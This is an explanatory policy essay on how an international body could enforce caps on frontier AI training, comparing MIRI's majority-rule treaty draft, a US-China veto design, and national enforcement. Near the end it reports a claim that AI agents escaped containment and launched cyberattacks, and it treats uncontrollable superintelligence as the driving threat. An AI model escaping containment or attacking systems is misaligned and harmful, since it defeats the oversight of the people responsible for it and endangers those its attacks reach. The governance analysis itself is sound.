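# Designing impartial international enforcement of limits on AI development without a veto

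## What enforcing limits on AI would involve and what a veto does

Developers build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems by training them, a process in which computers adjust billions of internal numbers over weeks or months until the system performs well. Several groups have proposed that states agree to cap or halt the training of the most capable systems. Their main fear is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every mental task, which its makers might be unable to control. Such an agreement would have to bind states that distrust one another and rely on AI for military and economic strength. Someone would have to enforce it. An enforcement body is an international organisation with the power to find violations and to order or carry out a response. Much of the difficulty in designing one is deciding who, if anyone, can stop it from acting.

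### The proposed limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, has drafted two detailed agreements. It published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* in September 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a reworked version, followed that November. The drafters call their numbers best guesses, but the main figures are the same in both texts.

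Most of the limits are compute thresholds, which cap the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one system. States would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it beforehand and accept monitoring, while smaller runs would need no permission. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because developers have released many of them openly and nobody can recall the copies. The remaining limit applies to hardware. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspectors.

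The hardware limit helps enforce the limits on training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need around a week to perform 10^22 operations, which implies about two years for 10^24. Someone cheating with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the ban only very slowly, and a cluster big enough to break it quickly would itself be illegal.

Today's largest training runs probably exceed the proposed ban's threshold several hundred times over. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, outside estimates for 2025 were already above 10^26 FLOP, and the computing power used in frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. The leading companies could keep running many of their existing models but would have to stop training bigger ones.

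MIRI's researchers set the ceiling so low because training methods keep improving. By the estimate they use, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year, so a fixed threshold would allow increasingly capable systems. Both drafts therefore also restrict research into better methods. Both let the head of the agency change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but a council of states must approve the change for it to last beyond thirty days. An enforcement body for AI would keep revising the rule it enforces, which gives states another reason to care who controls it.

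### From a breach to a response

Enforcement takes four steps: detecting a breach, officially determining that it happened, ordering a response, and carrying out that response. Different people may hold the power at each step.

Computing power is easier to detect than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a large training run needs many physical chips, which inspectors can count and governments can withhold. A single firm, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because a violator could spread one training run over many modest sites. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. It is harder to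 verify what the chips are doing, and Scher and Thiergart judge that the great majority of the methods they survey need years of research first. Experts also disagree widely about how feasible it is to build devices into the chips that would prove to a rival state how they are being used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to completely impossible.

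For some time, detection would depend on physical access, whistleblowers, and what states' satellites and intelligence services pick up. The usual tool for checking a suspected site is a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit requested by another party. Under the September draft, the host state would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

A satellite photograph of a suspicious building has no legal effect until some person or council decides that a breach took place. Under the September draft, a state with a complaint first takes it to the accused government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the complainant, it can take the matter to the agency's council. The draft would ease the burden of proof by presuming that anyone training above the limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence, so an accuser would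 have to show the size of the run but not the intent behind it. An outsider would usually have to infer the size from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, and a government accused of a run just over the limit could dispute each of those figures.

Once there is a finding, the possible responses in the September draft run roughly in this order of severity:

- extra monitoring of the violator, or tighter restrictions on its AI work
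- an order to hand over AI hardware
- trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans
- cyber operations to sabotage the prohibited project
- seizure of the chips, or their interception on the way to the site
- military action to disable or destroy the hardware

The council has less authority over harsher measures. It could *require* monitoring and the surrender of hardware, but it could only *call for* sanctions and *recommend* the use of force.

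Member states would carry out the harsher measures, because the agency in the draft has no troops. The draft defines a protective action as a measure, up to military force, that a state itself takes to stop prohibited AI development. In an emergency, a state with credible evidence could take one on its own judgement, without waiting for an official finding or order, and the council would review it afterwards.

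### The Security Council's rule

The United Nations Security Council already has power over the middle two steps. Once it has determined that there is a threat to the peace, it can order sanctions that every UN member must apply, or authorise states to use force. It has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members (the permanent five), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

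Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not block a decision. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, which eleven members supported and three abstained on. A party to a dispute must abstain only when the Council is dealing with peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions or the use of force against itself. Other countries cannot change this rule over a permanent member's objection, because all five must ratify any Charter amendment.

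A veto is the power of one named state to stop a decision by voting against it. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has a veto and can use it to protect other governments as well as its own. For example, Russia has vetoed measures concerning Syria, and the United States has vetoed measures concerning Israel.

The veto is an especially serious obstacle to enforcing limits on AI. Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development, and both hold a veto. The Security Council therefore cannot act against the states most able to commit a dangerous breach. Under the September draft, a state should normally try other measures, including an appeal to the Council, before taking protective action. An appeal against either of the leading AI powers, or a country it protects, would probably be vetoed.

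A veto could apply to some steps of enforcement and not others. A veto over inspections can keep a breach hidden. If the veto covers only the response, the finding of a breach is still public, and other governments can act on it on their own if they are willing to take the risk.

The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when no decision is made. In the Security Council, no decision means no sanctions, so a blocking vote helps the accused. When training requires permission, blocking a decision can instead stop the developer. In the November draft, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may start only after an American and a Chinese inspector have both approved it in writing, so a single refusal stops it. In the September draft, training counts as approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days, unless it gives notice that it needs longer, so a state that paralysed the agency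 would allow the training to go ahead.

### Capture, impartiality and neutrality

States that hold a veto value it mainly as a defence against capture, which is control of an enforcement body by one state or bloc through votes, staff, money, information or troops. A bloc is a group of states likely to vote together when one of them is accused.

States could exploit the September draft at each of these points. A bloc with enough seats on the council could convict its rivals and acquit its friends. Whoever controlled the staff could influence inspectors' reports and the thresholds, which the agency's head can change overnight. Dues would fund the agency on a scale derived from that of the United Nations, where the United States and China pay the most, and a large payer could withhold its share when a case went against it. Influence through information is perhaps the hardest to police, because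 the agency would rely heavily on intelligence from its members. A state with excellent satellites could report every breach by its rivals and none by its allies without casting a vote or telling a lie. The agency would have no troops, so it could use force only against states that some armed member was willing to fight.

Governments that fear capture usually ask for an impartial body, but some of them mean a neutral one. An impartial body applies the same rules to every party, which can mean acting against a party that breaks them, while a neutral body takes no side whatever the parties do. Suppose two rival states have both promised to keep training runs below 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors find one of them training a model with 10^25. An impartial body would order that state to stop and leave the other alone, while a neutral body might urge restraint on both.

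Enforcement must be impartial, but an impartial agency can still look as if it favors one side. If one bloc commits most of the breaches, it will receive most of the orders, and its members will say that the agency serves their enemies. Counting the agency's decisions cannot show whether that accusation is true. The better test is whether the agency would have treated the other side the same way for the same conduct, but outsiders can seldom observe that directly.

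### The dilemma

A veto lets a state block enforcement against itself whether or not the accusation is true. For example, a state with a veto might be accused of training an AI system ten times over the limit. If the accusation is true, the state can veto any response, and the breach goes unaddressed. If a rival's intelligence service forged the evidence, the same veto protects the state from undeserved sanctions or an attack on its data centres.

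A veto is a crude but very reliable protection against capture of the enforcement body, because it stops a bad order however it came about. It is also a form of partial capture, since its holder can always block the body from acting, though it cannot make the body act. Without a veto, each bloc has to trust that its rivals will never assemble the votes or the evidence to turn the body against it.

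How a government weighs these two dangers will depend partly on what it believes about AI. A government that agrees with MIRI that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone may consider a single blocked response worse than any number of unjust ones. A government that thinks the danger remote and its rivals hostile has good reason to consider unjust responses the greater danger. The dispute over voting rules is therefore partly about the size of the risk, and no procedure will settle that part of it.

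No enforcement body for AI exists. In September 2026, more than twenty leaders asked UN members only to "explore creating an international institution" for standards and verification (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Proposals for enforcement fall into three positions. The first is to let a council decide by majority with no veto, as in the September draft. The second is to give each of the leading AI powers a veto, as Scher and colleagues do for the United States and China. The third is to create no such body and leave enforcement to states. President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, would lead to this third outcome.

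## The case for deciding by majority without a veto

Supporters of majority rule argue that a veto would protect the states most likely to break the limits. If the United States and China could veto enforcement, smaller states would be accepting inspections and penalties from which the leading AI powers could exempt themselves. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the 1946 atomic energy talks, argued against a veto for much the same reason.

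An exemption for even one leading state would soon defeat the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limits on anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Nuclear agreements have survived failures of this kind. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it, yet most experts credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states. MIRI's researchers think an AI agreement could not survive one such failure. In a note to their September 2025 draft, they compare a single superintelligence built outside such an agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

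Nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the draft, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Enforcers who waited for proof of danger might get it too late, so they would have to act on every breach, including those by great powers. But irreversibility is also a reason for caution, because majorities make mistakes and a mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed state could be irreversible too.

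A great power that shares MIRI's fears might lose little by giving up the veto. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower any government. He was arguing for a ban, not a voting rule. But if he is right, then apart from guarding against false accusations, a veto mostly protects a country's freedom to build something it has no interest in building.

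Weaker states also have reason to want majority rule. They cannot win a race to superintelligence or make the superpowers stop. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes their fallback as a "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with a superpower and hoping it respects their sovereignty after it wins. They would still have almost no control over whether the superpower's AI killed everyone. The paper therefore proposes that middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. If the superpowers could veto enforcement, these states would be little better off than under the wager.

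### The council of the International Superintelligence Agency

The September draft is the fullest attempt to turn this case into rules. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). A conference of all the parties would meet at least once a year, set policy and adopt the budget, while a 15-member Executive Council would decide individual cases. As on the Security Council, the permanent five would hold five seats, and the other ten members would be elected for two-year terms from across the world's regions, in this case by the conference. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. The council would appoint a Director-General for four years to run the technical staff.

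The main voting rules are as follows, with the numbers worked out for a full council:

| Decision | Support needed |
|---|---|
| Approve a challenge inspection | Majority of the council (8 of 15) |
| Find a breach and choose a response | Majority |
| Keep an urgent threshold change beyond 30 days | Majority of members present and voting |
| Appoint or recall the Director-General | Two thirds (10 of 15) |
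| Exempt an activity, such as medical AI, from the training limits | Two thirds (10 of 15) |
| Hold a valid meeting | Two thirds present (10 of 15) |

Under these rules, the United States could block an inspection of its own data centres only if seven other members also declined to support the inspection. The United States could vote on the inspection because the draft does not require an accused member to recuse itself.

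The table also shows an ambiguity. An inspection needs a majority of the whole council, but the draft does not specify whether a finding of breach needs the same or only a majority of those who vote. If it needs only the latter, six members at a meeting of ten could find a state in breach, although it takes eight to approve an inspection. Governments would presumably want to settle that before signing.

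The drafters took much of their dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to their notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they cut the time for answering an accusation from ten days to five because digital developments spread quickly. They also made decisions easier to pass. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, generally requires two thirds of its council for matters of substance, and its *Executive Council* page describes consensus as the usual practice. Before the conference of all its members votes, the chair must spend 24 hours seeking agreement, according to The Trench, a disarmament website. The ISIA's council would also have 24 hours to seek consensus on a change to the thresholds, but a simple majority could then decide.

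No state has a veto in the OPCW, so its record gives some idea of how a great power reacts to losing a vote. Orakhelashvili (2020) describes Russia's reaction after 82 of the 193 member states voted to have the organisation's staff identify who had used chemical weapons. Russia called the decision illegitimate. It complained that the OPCW was intruding on the work of the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, and that 111 members had not supported the decision (a count that includes any who abstained or stayed away). A great power convicted by eight votes to seven over its most valuable industry would probably protest much harder.

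### Where blocking power survives

Members of the ISIA's council could still block an inspection by staying away. A valid meeting needs ten members, so six absentees can prevent any decision, whereas voting down an inspection takes eight.

A boycott would do the most damage to emergency measures. Suppose the Director-General learns of a more efficient training method and immediately lowers the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. If six members then refuse to attend, the council cannot approve the change, the old ceiling returns after thirty days, and developers can start runs ten times larger. The September draft does not settle whether the Director-General could issue the same change again. One fix would be to let a second meeting go ahead with whoever attends.

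The drafters would have to make that repair before the treaty took effect, because amending it afterwards is extremely hard. A third of the parties must agree to consider an amendment, and every party must then accept it. If the council recommends the change, silence counts as consent, but one party can still block it by objecting within 90 days. Because this rule covers the voting procedures, every party, however small, would have a veto over changes to them. That would stop the great powers from voting themselves a veto later, but it would also let any one of six boycotting states block a fix to the quorum.

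An accused state also has some protection at the inspection stage. Both it and the state that requested the visit must approve the individual inspectors. The draft also limits challenge inspections to twenty a year in any one country, although a majority of the council can raise that number. The limit might favour a country with hundreds of data centres, because twenty inspections would cover only a small share of them.

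The ISIA's council cannot itself order sanctions or the use of force. The drafters' notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest that it pass recommendations for such measures to the General Assembly and to the Security Council, where they would again be subject to a veto.

International law makes it hard to avoid that veto by giving the agency more power. In an article on enforcing nuclear disarmament, Koplow (2016) considers a treaty that would let a new "veto-proof body" order military action against a violator. He objects that the drafters of the UN Charter guarded against this with Article 103, which gives the Charter priority over any other treaty. States therefore cannot escape the Charter's restrictions on force by signing a new agreement.

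### Protective actions and withdrawal

The September draft relies instead on self-defence, for which a state needs no vote in the Security Council. Its Article XII, on protective actions, claims that the scale and speed of the threat may justify pre-emptive action under Article 51 of the Charter. This is a bold reading, because Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI system is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. The parties would promise not to treat each other's measured protective actions as aggression and not to retaliate. Article XII also allows action against states outside the treaty, which would have made no such promise.

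Besides trying milder measures first when time allows, a state that acts must meet several conditions:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state may not use it to take territory or change a regime.
- The state must publish a statement of what it is targeting and what would make it stop, at the start or as soon as security permits.
- It must stop once the ISIA certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, once the violator has verifiably given up or destroyed the hardware, or once the acting state itself decides that the threat has abated.

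None of these conditions requires anyone else's consent beforehand. A state could bomb a data centre based on evidence that only its own intelligence service had seen. If the council later found the attack unjustified, it could treat it as a breach of the treaty, order the attacker to accept monitoring or surrender AI hardware, and ask other states to impose sanctions or take their own protective actions. Those penalties might do little to deter a nuclear-armed state.

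A great power that expected to lose votes could also threaten to leave, but the draft's withdrawal terms are meant to make that threat useless. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under ISIA-approved control or permanently disable them. After it leaves, it can still face protective actions if credible evidence shows it is working towards superintelligence.

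Formally, then, a state that withdraws is still not free to resume training. But if the United States withdrew, it would have to dismantle much of its AI industry on the instructions of an agency it had just rejected. If it refused, the agency would again depend on other states to act.

### What the 2023 compute cap treaty left open

Earlier drafts avoided most of these difficulties by postponing the design of the institution. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling MIRI also chose two years later. The parties would promise only to negotiate in good faith over an enforcement agency. That agency would adjust the thresholds and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build advanced AI safely, but the text does not include a council or voting rule for making that judgment.

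Until the agency existed, a state that suspected someone of developing a highly dangerous system would report it to the Security Council, where any permanent member has a veto. Parties in a dispute would negotiate or choose another peaceful method. A party could withdraw on six months' notice and would not have to give up its chips.

Miotti's looser text would be easier to sign because states could accept a limit before agreeing on who would judge them, and it could take effect after only two states had ratified it. But enforcement would depend on the Security Council and national governments while states negotiated that question, and a state that disliked the likely outcome could prolong the talks. Under the September draft, governments would have to address the voting question before they join.

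### Whether majority rule favours the best armed

The main objection to the September draft is that it removes the veto from findings but leaves the use of force to individual states. If the council found a small country in breach by nine votes to six, the United States or China could destroy the offending data centre within days, citing the council's recommendation. If the same nine members found the United States in breach, few governments would dare attack an American data centre, and many would hesitate even to impose sanctions. The strongest states would keep most of their immunity and gain a legal justification for attacking weaker ones.

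The precedents that supporters offer fit this objection rather well. Scher cites the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. These cases show that governments will sometimes use force to stop a dangerous programme. But each time, nuclear-armed states attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so the cases are poor evidence that governments would use force against a great power. Scher acknowledged in August 2025 that he did not know how effective the air strikes had been.

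Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer a partial reply in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book, which the September draft accompanies. They argue that leaders who understood superintelligence would enforce a ban to save their own lives. They imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all declaring that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival. The United States would then face China and Russia if it broke the limits, and China would face the United States and its allies if it did the same. A majority finding would help such a coalition act together, because it would give governments better grounds for acting than a rival's accusation.

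That reply depends on nuclear powers being willing to threaten one another. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement might lead to war and think the survival of humanity would justify fighting one. A government less sure of the danger from AI could reasonably prefer to tolerate a breach.

Chips may offer a less dangerous way to put pressure on a strong state. MIRI's governance researchers argue that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter countries that refuse to stop. Companies outside the great powers hold some of that control. TSMC is in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds all the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, as Miotti points out in Persuasion. The Dutch government could therefore help enforce a finding against a state that it could not compel by military force.

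Chip controls work slowly, however. A state that already has enough chips could finish a prohibited training run before a shortage affected it, so the controls work better against a long build-up than against a sudden breach. The Netherlands and Taiwan also rely heavily on American military support, which limits what they would risk against the United States.

Even with these weaknesses, majority rule has an advantage over a veto in dealing with great powers. Neither system can reliably force them to stop, but a majority can at least order an inspection and publish a finding, which gives other governments grounds to cut off chips or impose sanctions. The risk falls mainly on weaker states, because the council could authorise their enemies to attack them but could do little to protect them from an unjustified attack.

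Majority rule also needs the great powers to join. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that world leaders may never share their view of the danger. More than 30 countries have backed the Finnish-led call of September 2026 to explore a new institution, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. But the United States, China and India did not sign it when it appeared, as the Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* noted. Governments unwilling to endorse even exploring an institution are unlikely to accept a council that could convict them by eight votes to seven. MIRI itself replaced the 15-member council in its November 2025 draft with one that would begin with only the United States and China.

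## The case for giving the leading AI powers a veto

A majority council could find the United States or China in breach, but it could not make either of them stop. Supporters of a veto argue that no international body can coerce a nuclear-armed state that also leads in AI. In their view, such a state will not join an agreement whose decisions it cannot block, because its rivals could then vote to cripple an industry on which its military and economic strength depend. An agreement without that state would be worthless, since it would continue towards superintelligence while the members kept to the limits. Supporters therefore see a veto as necessary to get the leading powers to join. They consider it a small concession, because the council would give up only a power over those states that it could never have used.

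In return for granting the veto, the other members would get oversight of the leading powers' chips that they would not have if those powers stayed outside the agreement. Under MIRI's November 2025 draft, a state with a veto must still list its large chip clusters within 120 days, update the list every 90 days and accept continuous monitoring at the declared sites.

Withholding the veto could also make a confrontation more likely. Suppose a majority orders a nuclear power to shut down a data centre, and that state refuses. The majority must then either back down, which shows that strong states can ignore the limits, or move towards war. A council that needs the accused state's consent cannot give the order, so the two sides have to negotiate. The Soviet Union, which expected to lose most votes, defended the veto in the atomic energy talks of 1946.

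The least certain part of this argument is the claim that great powers will not join a body where other members can outvote them. China, Russia and the United States all belong to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. But chemical weapons contribute far less to these countries' power than AI does, and their willingness to accept majority rule may depend on how much losing a vote could harm them.

### Why an outvoted state might defect

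*Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) asks why so many international organisations decide by unanimity when standard theories of voting usually favour some kind of majority. It answers that those theories assume someone will enforce the result. A sovereign state that loses a vote can refuse to comply, so a voting rule lasts only if the losers choose to obey it.

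A 2003 working paper by Maggi and Morelli models voting among states as a repeated game. In each round, the states vote on a joint action, which could be a lower ceiling on AI training. The action works only if every member takes part. All members benefit equally, but the burden differs between them, and each knows only its own. A state that loses the vote can comply at a loss or defect. Defecting spares it the loss in that round but ends cooperation for good.

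In a simple example with three states, each gains 10 if all of them observe the new ceiling. Observing it costs 4 for a state with little at stake and 14 for a state whose industry would suffer badly, so a supporter comes out 6 ahead and an opponent 4 behind. When two states support the ceiling and one opposes it, the group gains 8 (6 + 6 − 4). If each state is equally likely to be for or against, majority rule brings it 1.75 per round on average. Unanimity brings only 0.75, because the states act only when all three are in favor, which happens in one case in eight. States that did not yet know which side they would be on would therefore prefer majority rule.

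The outvoted state, however, can save 4 by defecting. Against that it must weigh the future cooperation it would lose, which depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. All future rounds together are worth δ/(1 − δ) times the average gain, so the state complies only if:

4 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 1.75

When the discount factor δ is 0.9, future cooperation is worth 15.75 and the state complies, but at 0.5 it is worth only 1.75 and the state defects. The break-even point is about 0.7. Below that, majority rule breaks down the first time a state loses a vote, and unanimity becomes the better rule even though it achieves less in each round. Unanimity survives at any δ because it never requires a state to act against its own interest.

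A government might have a low δ because it expects to lose office soon or because the organisation seldom makes decisions. A government that expected an AI breakthrough to bring it lasting dominance would also have little reason to care about the next round.

High stakes have the same effect as a low δ. Suppose one decision in a hundred is ten times as important as the rest, so that a state saves 40 by defecting on it. At a δ of 0.9, future cooperation is worth about 17, so the state would obey the ordinary decisions but defect on the important one. Maggi and Morelli find that, over a middle range of δ, the best arrangement is majority rule for low-stakes issues and unanimity for high-stakes ones. Their example is the European Union, which keeps unanimity for foreign and security policy. A great power could therefore sensibly accept majority rule on chemical weapons and reject it on AI.

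Only unanimity removes the temptation to defect, so requiring a bigger majority does not solve the problem. If a council of 15 needed 12 votes instead of 8, fewer states would lose each vote, but each loser would gain just as much by defecting.

The main model treats all states as equally powerful, but the parties to an AI agreement would not be. Maggi and Morelli suggest, though they have not proved, that the best rule may then give a veto only to the powerful members, because they lose least if the organisation collapses. Suppose one of the three states could earn 1.4 per round on its own. With a δ of 0.9, it would lose only 3.15 if cooperation ended, so it would defect to save 4. If only that state has a veto, and an action also needs one other vote, each weaker state averages 1 per round. This is less than it would get under majority rule if all states complied, but more than the 0.75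 it would get if every state had a veto. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* (Macé and Treibich, 2021) also concludes that cooperation may require a veto for certain groups when nobody can enforce decisions.

Several of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. In the model, states choose the voting rule before they know which side they will be on, whereas the United States and China already know that limits on AI would affect them most. The model also assumes that everyone notices a defection at once, but a state might train a system in secret.

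A more serious mismatch is that the model covers the adoption of joint actions, while an enforcement body must also judge whether a state has broken its commitments. Vetoing a new restriction leaves other states no worse off than before, but a state that vetoes an inspection of its own secret data centre is hiding a breach of a promise it has already made. The model therefore supports a veto over new obligations, such as a lower training ceiling, much better than one over inspections and findings.

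### The council in the November draft

Scher and colleagues' draft gives the leading powers both kinds of veto. Its Executive Council begins with only the United States and China as members, and both must agree to any decision the draft calls "proactive". A Coalition Technical Body, a permanent staff under a Director-General, sits beneath the council and proposes and makes many of the detailed rules. Either council member can veto the body's decisions.

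| Decision | Who must agree | If either the US or China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Both governments | No inspection |
| Finding of a breach, and penalties | Both governments | No finding |
| Emergency change to a threshold | Director-General for 30 days, then both governments | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Exemption for an activity such as medical AI | Director-General, unless a government vetoes it | No exemption |
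| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both countries | The run cannot start |
| Sale of equipment for making AI chips | Both governments | No sale |
| Amendment to the agreement | Both governments | The old text stands |

The draft does not define a proactive decision, but a finding of breach appears to be one.

The technical body can often act first and face a veto later. Scher and colleagues defend this as a way to decide quickly in a fast-moving field while still letting each government block decisions it opposes. Their text is unclear about how soon a government can use its veto. Emergency changes remain in effect for thirty days, but each council member also has a general veto over the technical body, with no waiting period. If the general veto applies to emergency changes, either government could cancel an emergency limit on the day it was announced.

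Scher and colleagues give the United States and China such a large role because they consider them the preeminent superpowers. They say that no AI agreement would be viable without both countries, and conclude that it must accommodate their strategic interests. Another of their reasons is that a small council can revise the rules faster. They also expect each country to insist on checking the other for itself, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties, so the draft builds on both countries' intelligence services instead of replacing them. They kept the two-member council in the version they presented at a conference in 2026.

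They also compare the council to the board of governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear inspections. The comparison is loose, because the board has 35 members and none has a veto.

The November draft would let the United States avoid an inspection without any other member's support. Under the majority council that MIRI had proposed two months earlier, it would need seven other members on its side.

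### When a council member is the suspect

Article X of the November draft lets any party request a challenge inspection, but the inspection "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council". The article makes no exception for a member whose own territory is under suspicion, and the notes on it do not discuss that case. China could therefore block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one in its own territory or in an allied country. The same notes call challenge inspections a critical function, because parties that do not expect cheaters to be caught may fear that their rivals will cheat.

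The obvious fix, barring the accused state from voting, makes sense only in a larger council, because in a council of two it would leave the accused state's main rival as the only judge. Under the consensus rule, however, every new member would also get a veto, which it could use to shield its allies.

A defender of the draft can reply that the two powers would still have other ways to watch each other. Inspectors would already be at declared sites and could stay without a vote. The technical body must give both governments everything it learns, unfiltered. Both governments promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical surveillance, and all parties must offer asylum to whistleblowers. If China caught the United States cheating, it could believe its own evidence without an official finding. The finding would mainly help other governments decide whom to believe.

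This reply is convincing for large data centres but much less so for small hidden ones. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 advanced chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. By their figures, 1,000 H100 chips could reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Challenge inspections are most useful at sites of this size, where other evidence may justify suspicion but not prove a breach, and the suspect could veto the inspection.

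Under both the September and November drafts, a state can take protective action on credible evidence without a vote, even if the council is deadlocked. In practice, China would have to decide whether to sabotage or bomb an American data centre, or the United States a Chinese one. When a council member cheats, its rival therefore has much the same choices as it would without a treaty, except that it has better information and can cite the treaty as permission for the attack.

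### Third states under joint American and Chinese control

Every other government would join on worse terms. The ceilings on training apply to all parties equally, but the two council members would control much of what the others could do:

- Besides getting both inspectors' approval for a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data.
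- American and Chinese officials could interview a country's AI researchers, and the two governments could place auditors in organisations they considered high-risk.
- A company could not sell equipment for making AI chips, even to a buyer in its own country, unless both governments agreed.
- The council could cap the world's annual production of AI chips. If engineers develop a secure way to switch chips off remotely, it could also disable chips whose use it could not verify.
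- The two governments could amend the agreement for everyone. Other parties could recommend changes, but the council could ignore them.

Requiring consensus would give third states some protection. The council could not punish India, for example, unless both the United States and China agreed, and they seldom would. But the same requirement would work against a third state that needed permission. China alone could stop a Japanese company from training a medium-sized model or buying Dutch chipmaking machines, and the United States could do the same to an Iranian company. Either power could stall the AI industry of a country whose government it was on bad terms with, even if that government had broken no rule.

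Complaints against the two powers would have the opposite problem. Suppose the United States destroyed a data centre in Brazil and called it a protective action. The council would have to review the attack, but the United States could veto any finding that the attack was unjustified.

Taiwan's position would be especially awkward because its disputed status makes ordinary membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, much as it already accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then follow rules set by a council on which it had no seat and Beijing had a veto.

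Staying out would have disadvantages too. Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would need authorisation to sell them even other advanced chips, such as those in smartphones. Outsiders could also still face protective actions.

Third states would still gain from joining. They would get AI chips with a presumption of approval, and the two council members would pay the technical body's regular budget. Third states could also request inspections, and the council could invite some of them into its discussions and share sensitive information with them. Scher and colleagues also expect that states with significant power or special leverage over AI might win council seats. The Netherlands, as the home of ASML, would have a good claim, but most countries have no comparable leverage.

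Some governments might accept a lesser role in return for a limit on the United States and China, which would be their most important gain. Non-nuclear states made a similar bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. The AI agreement would treat states with the lesser role better in one respect, because its training ban would also bind the council members, while the nuclear treaty let five states keep the weapons it denied to everyone else.

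That equality would last only as long as the United States and China wanted it. Together they could amend the agreement to raise the training ceiling or exempt a joint project, and no other party could stop them. Other countries would have to rely on the rivalry between the two to keep the limits in place.

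## The case for leaving enforcement to states

Supporters of the third position would leave the power to punish with national governments instead of an international enforcer, though they disagree about much else. The American government rejects an enforcement body partly because it sees no need to limit AI development. Some security analysts take the danger of superintelligence seriously but expect states to stop one another's projects by threatening to sabotage them.

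### The American case for national control

The United States presented its case to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. France had called the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment that summer and launched cyberattacks, and called for licensing the most advanced AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, urged international cooperation.

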